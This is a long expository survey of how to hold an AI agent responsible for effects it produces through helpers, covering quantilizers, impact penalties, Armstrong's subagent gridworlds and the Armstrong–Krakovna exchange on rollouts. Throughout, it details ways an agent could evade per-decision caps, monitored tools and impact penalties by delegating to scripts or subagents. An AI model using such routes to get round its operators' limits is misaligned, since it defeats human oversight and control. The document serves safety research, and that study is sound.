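# Holding an AI agent to account for what its helpers do: causal responsibility measures

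## How limits on single decisions miss effects produced through helpers

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal and chooses a series of actions to achieve it. Agents often act through helpers, such as scripts, other AI models, machines and people. Causal responsibility measures are rules for deciding how much of the result to attribute to the agent that used the helpers. They matter for AI safety because many proposed safeguards limit what an agent itself does in a single decision, and such limits can miss effects the agent produces through a helper.

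The word "helper" covers any program, machine, AI instance or person through which an agent produces an effect; much of the literature uses "subagent". Keeping the category broad is useful. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on agents that accept correction by their operators, models a sub-agent simply as a new physical process that the agent can create. In its example, an agent running a car factory can pause production to build a second assembly line with a sub-agent in charge. One version of the sub-agent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other has no such provision. One of the paper's agent designs is indifferent to building the line that nobody can stop, while another avoids it.

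Current software agents routinely start helpers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default runs up to twenty subagents at once in the background, and subagents can start further subagents down to three layers. Claude can also decide on its own to start a "fork", a copy that inherits the whole working context. If a parent agent is in one of the more permissive modes, its mode overrides the permission mode that a user has set for its subagent.

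### Why limit a single decision

The usual reason for limiting an agent is that it plans with an imperfect picture of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Its estimate of how good a plan is will be a proxy, right in familiar cases and possibly far off in strange ones. An agent that searches hard for the plan with the highest estimate tends to end up with a strange one. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control.

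A per-decision limit caps either the effect of one decision or the amount of optimization that goes into it. "Delete no more than 10 files per command" caps the effect. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, caps the optimization. It starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a competent person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. It ranks these actions by a score, keeps only the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and draws an action at random from what remains of the distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes how the agent imitates the trusted distribution at q = 1 and turns into an ordinary maximizer over the actions in that distribution as q shrinks towards zero.

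Take 1,000 equally likely commands and q = 0.1. The quantilizer keeps the 100 best-scoring commands and picks each with probability 1/100, where the trusted distribution gave it 1/1,000. No command has become more than ten times likelier. In general, writing P(a) for the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's,

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q.

An action may also do harm that the score leaves out. A quantilizer chooses each action with at most 1/q times the probability that the trusted distribution gives it. Weighting these probabilities by the harm each action does and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are in the top-scoring fraction.

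The guarantee holds only if someone supplies a trusted distribution whose expected cost is low. Carey shows that if the hidden part of an action's value can be unboundedly good as well as unboundedly bad, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. In Carey's 2019 experiments on three simulated control tasks and games, quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximized the flawed score, but they clearly beat imitation on only one task, and only at q = 0.01.

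For helpers, the important condition is that the bound covers only one decision. Suppose disaster follows only from one particular sequence of three commands. If each command is ten times likelier under the quantilizer, the sequence may, in the worst case, be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times likelier. If the harm from each decision did not depend on the others, the harms would add, and the total would stay within ten times the trusted total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to a standard model of step-by-step choice and describes this as essentially a generalization of the repeated case, assuming independent harms. But the steps of a dangerous plan often matter only in combination, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

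A quantilizer might escape its limit by building a maximizer to do the work. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* takes the less hopeful view that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing procedure in the agents it builds. MIRI's answer is reassuring only to the extent that delegation is rare among trusted actions, and it is not rare in the kind of work Claude Code does. If people start a helper in one decision out of twenty, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may start one in half of its decisions. The bound on expected harm still holds, since the harm from a start command includes whatever the helper goes on to do. But the helper's own choices, perhaps thousands of them, need not come from any trusted distribution, which makes it very hard to establish that the start command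 had a low expected harm.

### A script that deletes 1,000 files

Suppose an agent has the job of freeing disk space and may delete at most 10 files per decision. Its operator enforces this by counting the deletions in each command. The agent then issues a command that deletes no files itself but starts a script, which the rules permit, and the script deletes 1,000 files. Every decision the agent made was within the limit, even though its command caused the deletions. Twenty subagents, each with its own allowance of 10, could also delete 200 files in a single round.

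Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) make the same point about business software in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments. Reading a database is harmless by itself, but reading it and then emailing an outsider may be a leak, and inspecting either step alone would not reveal it. They also describe an agent that bypasses the email tool its operator monitors by writing a small function to send email. In another case, an advisory agent at a bank reads confidential data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that a policy has to judge each proposed action by all the steps that led to it, including those taken by other agents. Their conclusion identifies what an operator should examine, but not how much of what a helper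 did should count against the agent, which is a question about causes.

Structural causal models are the standard notation for such questions. A model of this kind is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its causes and, where chance plays a part, a noise term. Let A be 1 if the agent starts the helper and 0 if not, H be 1 if the helper runs, and D be 1 if the files are gone. Then

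H := A
D := H

The sign := means that A determines H, not the reverse. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes whatever depends on that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. If someone forces the flame to low by hand, the meat comes out rare instead of well done, but the gas knob stays at high because its setting doesn't depend on the flame. In the file example, setting H to 0 saves the files and leaves A at 1.

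A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case, with the same noise, if something had been different. Suppose the script runs only when the server has spare memory, and the server had enough that day. A forecast for next week would have to average over days with and without spare memory, while the counterfactual for that day keeps the memory as it was and changes only the agent's command.

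The simplest use of counterfactuals is the but-for test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases (civil suits over injury). An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. If A is set to 0, H becomes 0, and so does D. Starting the script was therefore a but-for cause of the loss of all 1,000 files, although the agent itself deleted none. The result is the same for a longer chain, provided that each helper runs only because the one before it started it. With ten helpers in a row, setting A to 0 still saves the files. In these cases, the test catches the effect produced through helpers, which the 10-file cap missed.

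### The same script with a standby

Add a clean-up process that belongs to someone else and has the same 1,000 files on its list. It stands ready (S = 1) and runs (R = 1) only if the agent's helper has not already done the work:

H := A
R := S and not H
D := H or R

| Case | A | S | H | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent does not start its helper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
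| Standby not ready | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the standby in place, the files are deleted whether or not the agent acts. Under the but-for test, the agent is therefore not responsible, even though its script deleted them.

Philosophers call this preemption, since one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup that would have produced it. Their standard example has the same equations, as *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) sets them out. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, and his rock would have shattered it a moment later. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the but-for test separately to each of the four variables other than the bottle, and none passes. Yet people commonly want to call Suzy's throw a cause, as Halpern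 (2015) says in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Formal definitions of actual cause recover that judgment by holding Billy's miss fixed while varying Suzy's throw. Whether a safety limit should follow that judgment is less obvious than it looks, because the owner of the files would have lost them anyway.

### What "doing nothing" means

For an agent that takes many steps, we also have to choose which alternative history to compare with. There are two main candidates in work on impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward in proportion to how far it changes the world from a baseline. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews both under slightly different names. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at every step from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had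 done nothing at the latest step only, so it includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier.

In the first version of the file example, without the standby, the inaction baseline gives a difference of 1,000 files at every check after the deletion. The stepwise baseline assigns the whole difference to the decision to start the script. Once the script is running, doing nothing leaves it running, so the agent's later steps add no difference. The stepwise baseline therefore detects the deletion only if it projects the histories with and without the launch far enough ahead. A one-day projection misses a script that waits a week before deleting anything. With the other party's standby in place, both baselines give zero, for the same reason that the but-for test does.

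Either baseline has to come from a model of the world, and the proposals that Naiff and Goel review use the agent's own imperfect model. Naiff and Goel also discuss penalties on changes in the agent's own abilities. Using helpers gives the agent a separate way to avoid these penalties.

### Three tests and a proposal

A limit is decomposition-resistant if its total charge does not fall when the agent reaches the same outcome in smaller steps, through helpers, or with spare helpers standing by. The file example gives a test for each:

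- Splitting into steps: the agent deletes the 1,000 files itself, in 100 decisions of 10. The total charge should be no lower than for deleting them all at once.
- Handing over to a helper: the agent starts the script. The charge should be no lower than if the agent had deleted the files itself.
- Adding spare helpers: a standby is ready to delete the same files if the script does not. The charge should be no lower than without the standby.

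The 10-file cap misses deletions split across several decisions, because it keeps no running total, and deletions handed to a helper, because it counts only the agent's own. Adding up but-for effects over the whole run catches both, but it attributes no loss to the agent when a standby would have deleted the files anyway. This matters because an agent can start a standby itself. Changing either of its two decisions alone would then not save the files, so a but-for test applied to each decision separately would attribute no loss to either, even though the agent caused all of it. The inaction baseline does catch this, because an agent that did nothing from the start would have set up neither process. It still misses the case where the standby belongs to someone else.

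In its simplest form, the proposed remedy is to charge the agent for every outcome it is causally or counterfactually responsible for, whoever carries it out. As a formula,

total charge = sum over outcomes of (cost of the outcome × the agent's responsibility for it),

where responsibility runs from 0 to 1. The limit then applies to the total. With no standby, starting the script carries a charge of 1,000 against an allowance of 10, and the agent may not start it. The formula leaves "responsibility" undefined, and this is where the four main views part.

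On one view, an agent is accountable for every difference between the actual world and the world in which it did nothing, no matter who acted in between. A second view excludes what other agents freely choose. It subtracts the agent-specific effect, which is the part of an action's effect that passes through the later choices of a named set of other agents. On a third view, which grew out of the literature on preemption, the agent is accountable if its action was an actual cause of the outcome under a formal definition. Its accountability is scaled by a degree of responsibility, which falls as more other things would have to change for the action to make a difference. The last view uses no counterfactuals and bases accountability on a log of who started, instructed or authorized whom.

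## Why penalties on an agent's own abilities can be escaped through a helper

A designer can try to limit what an agent is able to do instead of working out who caused what. Money, passwords and computing power make many goals easier to reach, so a penalty on large changes in ability should discourage the agent from gathering the means to do harm, including kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. But the penalty is based only on the agent's own ability, and the agent may be able to build another agent.

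### A charge on changes in ability

Attainable utility preservation starts from the possibility that the designers have given the agent the wrong reward function, the rule that scores its behavior. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, add a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some other goal the agent might have had. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

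penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with values of 0.5 and 0.4 if the agent does nothing. Obtaining an administrator's password would raise the first value to 0.8 and leave the second unchanged. The penalty is 0.3, which is a third of the do-nothing total of 0.9. Multiplying that third by λ, which is 0.67 by default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, reduces the agent's reward by about 0.22.

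The penalty applies to both gains and losses in ability. Turner and colleagues include gains, even though nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal, because an agent about to be switched off could keep all its Q-values high by hiding in the factory. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for agents with the penalty to complete tasks without side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. One version, which learned without a model of the world, failed to leave its off-switch alone because shutdown came too late for a one-step comparison to detect.

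The method is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ as the agent runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But λ only scales the penalty for measured changes. If the scores still measure the agent's own abilities, an agent that can work through a helper without changing those abilities avoids the penalty, however large λ is.

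Relative reachability is a close relative that charges only for losses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state x from a state s as a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the sooner the agent could get there and 0 if it never could. With s′ for the baseline state,

loss(s; s′) = average over all x of max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0).

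Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases rules out far more states, so it incurs a larger penalty.

Both formulas refer to a particular agent. Each Q-value assumes that this agent will choose the later actions, and each reachability value concerns which states of the world this agent could bring about. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls such measures indexical, a term for words like "I" and "here" whose reference depends on who uses them. An indexical measure counts a helper's abilities only to the extent that the agent could use them.

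### Armstrong's two buttons

In early 2020 Armstrong built a toy world to illustrate this gap. A robot moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. It earns 1 point for its task the first time a robot steps on a blue button in the east. The only auxiliary goal is also worth 1 point, earned the first time any robot steps on a red button. The red button represents a dangerous power that the designers want the agent to avoid.

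A point that arrives d turns from now counts for γᵈ, where γ is a little less than 1. The robot starts 8 turns from the red button, so its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal is γ⁸. With γ = 0.95, that is about 0.66. It would be 0.95 if the robot stood one square from the button. The robot can assemble three pieces lying beside it into a second robot, the helper.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing on that turn alone. If the agent does nothing, the two sides of the comparison are identical and the penalty is zero, whatever else is happening in the world. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) concludes that, under any measure that uses the plain form of this baseline, the agent can do nothing forever without penalty once the helper is running. Such a measure can therefore penalize the agent only for building the helper.

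Building the helper also incurs no penalty. While the agent assembles the pieces, it stays 8 turns from the red button, as it would if it did nothing. It programs the helper to wait two turns and then do whatever the agent wants done. Switching the helper on incurs no penalty either, because the agent could still set off for the red button and arrive in 8 turns. Armstrong's more general method is to program the helper so that, if the agent pursued the auxiliary goal, the helper would assist or obstruct it just enough to keep the agent's expected score the same. Once it is clear that the agent is doing something else, the helper can act without this restriction.

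As with the 10-file cap, the loophole comes from penalizing each action separately. A commenter on Armstrong's *In theory* (2020) also observed this.

### The inaction baseline and the short corridor

The inaction baseline is harder to get around, because it compares the present with a world in which the agent never did anything. In Armstrong's world nothing moves by itself, so the baseline ability stays at γ⁸ throughout. Counting gains only, the penalty in each turn is proportional to

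max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸),

where d is the agent's current distance from the red button. It is zero as long as the agent stays at least 8 turns away.

Two routes lead to the blue button. The short corridor runs past the red button, so an agent that takes it is penalized on every turn it spends within 8 squares of that button. A long, winding corridor avoids the penalty but takes 28 turns, which reduces the task's value to γ²⁸, or about 0.24. A one-way door near the blue button stops the agent from turning back towards the red button at the end.

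The helper can take the short corridor in 9 turns. If building it takes 5 turns, the point arrives after 14 and is worth about 0.49, twice what the agent would earn by walking. Building the helper is the better choice whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns. The helper passes just above the red button and could step onto it in one move, but the penalty is based on the agent, which is still 8 turns away at its starting point. Without the one-way door, the agent has even more reason to build the helper, because the long route also brings the agent too close to the red button, and building the helper incurs a lower penalty than any other way of finishing the task.

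The agent avoids the penalty only if it gives up some control over the helper. If the helper would obey when the agent shouted "go south" while the helper stood above the red button, the agent could get the button pressed in one turn, so its ability would be 0.95 and it would be penalized. The agent does best to fix the helper's program early and make it hard to change, because a nearly finished helper that it could still reprogram would count as added power.

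The penalty still restrains the helper to some extent. Suppose the red button lies across the short corridor, so that any robot using the corridor has to step on it. As the helper approaches the button, an agent that wanted it pressed would only have to wait, so the agent's measured ability rises, and the penalty rises with it. The helper therefore has to go the long way round. This limit is weaker than the one on the agent, because it keeps the helper from pressing the button but not from becoming able to press it.

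How much a helper weakens the penalty depends on what else the helper can do. Armstrong's *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful describes a corridor lined with squares that permanently give any robot standing on them the ability to teleport. Teleporting is the only way to reach the red button. An agent under the penalty zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves away from the nearest of these squares. Its helper walks straight onto one and teleports to the blue button. The helper can gain the power that the penalty was meant to keep from the agent, as long as it does not use that power to reach the red button.

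### Losses of ability

A penalty on lost ability is harder to escape. Armstrong moves the red button so that the agent starts 15 turns away, and he penalizes the agent whenever its ability falls below γ¹⁵. He also leaves the helper without legs, so the agent has to give up its own and can no longer reach the red button. If the helper doesn't press the button for it, the agent's ability drops from γ¹⁵ to zero, and the penalty is the difference. If the helper does press the button, the point is no longer available, the agent's ability is zero from then on, and the agent is penalized again.

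An agent can avoid the penalty by using an obedient helper. It can give its legs to the helper and send the helper to the blue button, as long as it could have ordered the helper to the red button instead. The agent then keeps its ability through the helper, and this penalty was only meant to preserve that ability.

The general argument takes a few lines. Fix the helper's program, and let P be the most the agent could achieve on some auxiliary goal, given how the helper would respond. Let P* be the most that agent and helper could achieve if both worked for that goal. The pair could always do what the agent and the programmed helper would have done, so

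P* ≥ P.

An agent and its helper together are at least as able as the agent alone. If the penalty falls as ability rises, the pair's penalty would never exceed the agent's, so keeping the agent's penalty low also keeps the pair's low. If the penalty rises with ability, keeping the agent's penalty low doesn't limit the pair, whose ability may be enormous even when the agent's measured ability is small.

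If an agent's helper script deletes 1,000 files that have no backups, no state in which the files exist can be reached afterward, whichever program deleted them. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline therefore penalizes the agent for the loss. But a script that copies the same files to a stranger destroys nothing, so a penalty on lost ability might not apply.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes both increases and decreases in the agent's abilities, so the agent has to avoid both at once. Armstrong compares the solution to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. In one version of his world, the helper has the only pair of legs. It stays within 8 squares of the red button, ready to go there on request, but makes sure that the trip would take 8 turns, so the agent's measured ability stays the same.

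The table below combines the results by measure and baseline from Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* (2020) with his finding on the stepwise baseline. "Twenty billion questions" is his older proposal, which compares the expected values of a very large number of facts about the world with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

| Measure | What it charges for | Can the agent build a helper without a charge? | Does a helper defeat it under stepwise inaction? | Does a helper defeat it under inaction? |
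|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losses of the agent's ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Gains and losses of the agent's ability | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong gives a worked example and proves which constraints carry over to the pair, but he does not prove that an agent in a realistic setting could satisfy all the conditions at once. Doing so becomes harder as the number of auxiliary goals grows. He thinks a capable agent would manage, since it has many more actions to choose from than a robot on a grid and its helper can be clever too. The agent also only needs a lower penalty than it would incur by doing the work itself, not a penalty of zero.

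### Restricting one's own future

Armstrong came to see the helper as one example of a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by removing some of its own later options. In the first gridworld, suppose the agent can make itself unable to turn while walking. It can then walk down the short corridor past the red button without a helper and without any gain in measured ability, because it can no longer turn towards the button. In the notation above, each Q-value is a maximum over everything the agent might do from then on, so removing options can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

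In his extreme case, an agent is sealed inside its own helper, which has promised to obey certain orders that the agent will never give. The agent's abilities are formally unchanged, but the helper, which is in practice the same agent with fewer restrictions, does whatever it wants.

In the discussion of Armstrong's *Appendix*, Turner described the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power as the main challenge still open in impact measurement. He proposed, also in 2020, dropping the separate auxiliary goals and measuring the agent's ability to pursue its own task. An agent might become powerful without getting better at some arbitrary goal, but if it seeks power for the sake of its task, that power should increase its ability at the task. A helper that kept the measured ability low would then have to hold the agent back from its own task.

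Armstrong replied that the agent could avoid the penalty through timing. Suppose the helper takes N turns to build. If the agent finishes in N turns, the helper is programmed to hold the agent back for one turn and then pursue the task. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the helper starts on the task at once. Either way, exactly one turn is lost, so at every stage of the work, building and pausing leave the agent with the same expected score, and the penalty for building is zero. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner listed this among the remaining problems with his formula but doubted it would be fatal, since earlier objections to the method had turned out to be fixable design details.

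### Krakovna's defense of rollouts

Victoria Krakovna, first author of the relative reachability paper, attributed much of the problem to the baseline. In her view, the plain stepwise baseline was not a fair test because, without a projection into the future, it misses all delayed effects, with or without helpers. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which project what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given moment on. For every k, they compare the outcome of acting now and then idling for k turns with the outcome of idling for all k + 1 turns.

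A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that rollouts would normally penalize the agent for building a helper. They fail in the teleporter example because the auxiliary reward goes to the agent only for pressing the red button itself, and the helper never goes near that button. A designer can choose a better auxiliary goal, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the helper was built. If the agent builds nothing and idles, the world stays in that state. If it builds a helper and idles, the helper changes something and triggers the reward, so the two rollouts differ and the agent is penalized.

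One of the two objections in Armstrong's comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* is that choosing such a reward requires a general account of what a helper is, a problem he suspects has no solution. Krakovna replied that the designer only needs to recognize the starting state and doesn't have to classify the others. She seems to be right, at least for a world that stays still when the agent does. In an office or on the internet, the world leaves its starting state within a second whatever the agent does, so both projections would earn the reward and the difference between them would disappear. The designer would then need goals that a helper's activity affects but ordinary change does not, and choosing those brings back part of the problem Armstrong raised.

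Armstrong's other objection is that the agent is penalized once for building the helper and can then idle without further penalty. Operators will set the weight of the penalty low enough to permit useful work. Suppose that the agent incurs a penalty of 1 unit per turn for 20 turns if it does a job itself, and 6 units if it builds a helper to do it. Any weight that makes the job worth doing itself also makes the helper worth building. Krakovna accepted that the two penalties have to be compared, and said she had only wanted to show that building a helper does not escape the penalty.

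Krakovna also gave a reason why using a helper might incur a smaller penalty. When an agent drives along a winding road, the rollouts compare each turn of the wheel with not turning, which would mean a crash, so the agent incurs a penalty at every bend for keeping the car on the road. If it builds a helper to drive instead, there is only one comparison, made when it builds the helper. She considers this a general flaw in rollouts that needs fixing.

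Armstrong's own analysis moved somewhat closer to Krakovna's. In an early version, the agent released its helper with a harmless signal, such as spinning on the spot, which showed that the agent was no longer idling as in the projection. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that the signal would itself be penalized, since the projection that followed it would show the helper acting freely. Armstrong corrected the argument and now holds that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the agent builds the helper. Krakovna is still right that rollouts can penalize an agent for what its helper will do to the auxiliary goals. Armstrong is also still right that the helper may gain abilities those goals don't measure, and that the agent may find the penalty worth accepting. His claim about accepting the penalty is a plausibility argument, and nobody in the exchange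 tested it on a learning agent.

### A helper or a boulder

The direct remedy would be to count the helper's abilities as part of the agent's. When the helper is just above the red button, it could press the button in one move, so its ability is 0.95, and the agent's penalty could be based on that figure instead of the agent's own 0.66. But someone would then have to specify which things in the world are helpers and what each of them could do.

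Armstrong argues against this with the example of a boulder. The helper in his gridworld doesn't have to be clever, because it only travels in a straight line. A boulder that the agent sets rolling down the corridor would reach the blue button just as well. It is unclear what it would mean to suppose that the boulder "decided" to go south as it rolled past the red button, since its momentum rules that out. But the helper's program, which is also a physical state of a physical object, rules out going south just as firmly. Armstrong sees no principled way to distinguish the helper from the boulder.

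If we distinguish helpers from objects by whether they can react to what they meet, a language model counts as a helper, but a fixed script that deletes 1,000 files counts as an object, like a boulder. Nor does it help to say that the agent might have programmed the helper differently, since it might also have pushed the boulder in a different direction. This is a serious problem for a penalty on ability, which depends on what the helper could have done and didn't. It is much less serious for a penalty on what actually happens. If the agent pushes a boulder through a server, we can penalize it for the broken server without deciding whether the boulder had options.

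Penalizing gains in everyone's ability would also avoid drawing the line, but it would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at pursuing an auxiliary goal. To penalize helpers' gains but not people's, the measure would have to draw the line after all. Turner called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement and maintained that the right solution is conceptually simple. But his solution measures the agent's own power, and Armstrong's helper escapes the penalty by leaving that measure unchanged.

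## The view that every difference from inaction should count

The first of the four views penalizes the agent for every difference from a world in which it does nothing. Because this penalty is based on what happens to the world, it does not have to distinguish Armstrong's helper from his boulder.

### One charge for the whole plan

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent will do in every situation. Arbital's *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article for an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, picks out a policy π₀ under which the agent does nothing. It then penalizes any other policy π in proportion to

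E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖ ].

Here o | π is the outcome of following π, the double bars stand for the distance between two outcomes, and E averages over everything the agent is uncertain about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent's overall goal as

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R the penalty and μ the weight of the penalty. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no number of extra paperclips can make up for a very large impact.

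In the file example, let the distance be the number of files that exist in one world but not the other. If the agent does nothing, all the files survive. The charge is therefore 1,000 whether the agent deletes them in one command, in 100 commands that delete 10 each, through a script, or through twenty subagents that delete 50 each. A script that works only half the time has an expected charge of 500. A standby lowers the charge only if it belongs to somebody else. For the same reason, two agents that back each other up can each appear harmless.

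This calculation doesn't require a definition of "helper", because any helper that the agent starts is missing from the inaction world, so whatever the helper does counts as a difference. Naiff and Goel accordingly say that whether the agent creates a subagent is irrelevant to such a measure. According to Arbital, successors also pose no obvious problem, provided that the penalty is part of the agent's goal, not its method of searching for plans. An agent with that goal also wants the agents it builds to have few side effects.

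An agent that acts over many steps needs a charge for each step, and a careless version counts the same effect again and again. If the operator checks the disk daily for 30 days, 1,000 missing files become a charge of 30,000. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) prefers the stepwise baseline partly because it avoids this repetition. But the stepwise baseline is also the one that Armstrong's helper defeats most easily. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, offer a way to keep the inaction baseline. If dₜ is the distance from the baseline at step t, and γ is the discount factor, they charge only for the change:

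charge at step t = γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ.

When we discount these penalties and add them up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀd_T − d₀, where T is the last step. Since d₀ is zero, the total depends only on the agent's final impact. With γ = 1, an agent that deletes the files itself receives a penalty of 10 a hundred times. An agent that starts a script to delete them receives no penalty for the command and a total of 1,000 while the script runs, even if the agent does nothing during that time. The totals match, but an agent whose script waits until after step T to delete the files still receives no penalty. In gridworld experiments, the penalty prevented side effects and still let the agents complete their tasks.

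### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong's first attempt at such a measure, in *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, already involved a helper. A "master" AI has a single action, writing the source code of a "disciple" AI that will do the work. The code passes along a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The penalty compares the world in which the code gets through with the world in which it doesn't, so the master is penalized only for what the disciple does.

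The version by Armstrong and Levinstein applies the same device to one AI. Let X be the event that a signal gets through an unstable gas and switches the AI on, and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. No two worlds match atom for atom, so they describe each world w by a list V_w of answers to billions of varied questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One possible penalty is then

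R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

This is a total-difference penalty that uses "the AI never came on" as the inaction baseline. It measures how the world turned out, regardless of who caused it. A sufficiently powerful AI could take over the world and then keep the answer to every question at its expected value. The questions are meant to catch it earlier, since it would have to keep all the answers at their expected values while it was gaining power. The designers leave out anything tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption, and seal the machine in a box so that turning it on does not by itself change anything outside.

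Taken literally, the maximum in this formula fails when there are many questions. Suppose that 1,000 of them are as unpredictable as coin tosses and one more is whether the files still exist. The agent lowers the probability of "yes" to that question from 0.99 to 0.01. Any complete list of answers has a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in either world, so the largest difference in a list's probability, and therefore the penalty, is practically zero. Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the sum gives 0.98, as it should. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and allow for softer versions. Armstrong later described the measure as comparing the expected answer to each question separately, which also works.

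### If everything affects everything

Penalizing an agent for the number of things it affects would be simpler, but every action would get the same penalty, so the penalty wouldn't change which action is best. Every action affects everything in its future, since even a twitch of the thumb exerts a tiny gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy. Arbital points out that this failure could appear late. An agent may behave well in training because, in its crude model, most actions leave most things alone. Once it learns more physics, the penalty stops distinguishing between actions, possibly when the agent is too clever for anyone to switch off.

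Measuring how far things move, instead of counting how many move, handles the thumb example, but someone then has to decide which movements matter. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. *Worrying about the Vase* objects that a plain distance also ignores direction, so it penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking one. A post from the Future of Life Institute adds that such a measure treats reversible and irreversible effects alike.

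The distance therefore has to include some human judgment about what is important, which its designers had hoped to avoid. Naiff and Goel think this judgment is easier to supply than a full account of human values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a big change, and if they don't, the designer can use the highest estimate. Rough stand-ins are also good enough. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but a measure that reacts to its disappearance would also react to much that they do care about. I see no reason in the helper problem to doubt this, because a file's importance doesn't depend on which process deletes it.

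### Hidden among the hurricanes

Even a well-chosen distance works poorly in chaotic systems. Suppose that a hurricane will strike one of ten coasts next year, each with probability 0.1, and that any action by the agent, however small, disturbs the air enough to randomly reselect the coast. The coast then differs between the world where the agent acts and the world where it does nothing with probability 0.9, so an agent that only makes breakfast has an expected charge of 0.9 displaced hurricanes. An agent that deliberately steers the storm to the third coast has the same expected charge, because the storm would have gone there anyway with probability 0.1. Once the agent does anything at all, steering the hurricane adds nothing to its expected charge.

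Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe the resulting dilemma in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A heavy penalty stops the agent from doing anything, while a light one lets harmful effects through along with the chaotic ones. Describing outcomes in less detail doesn't solve the problem, since a hurricane is visible at almost any level of detail.

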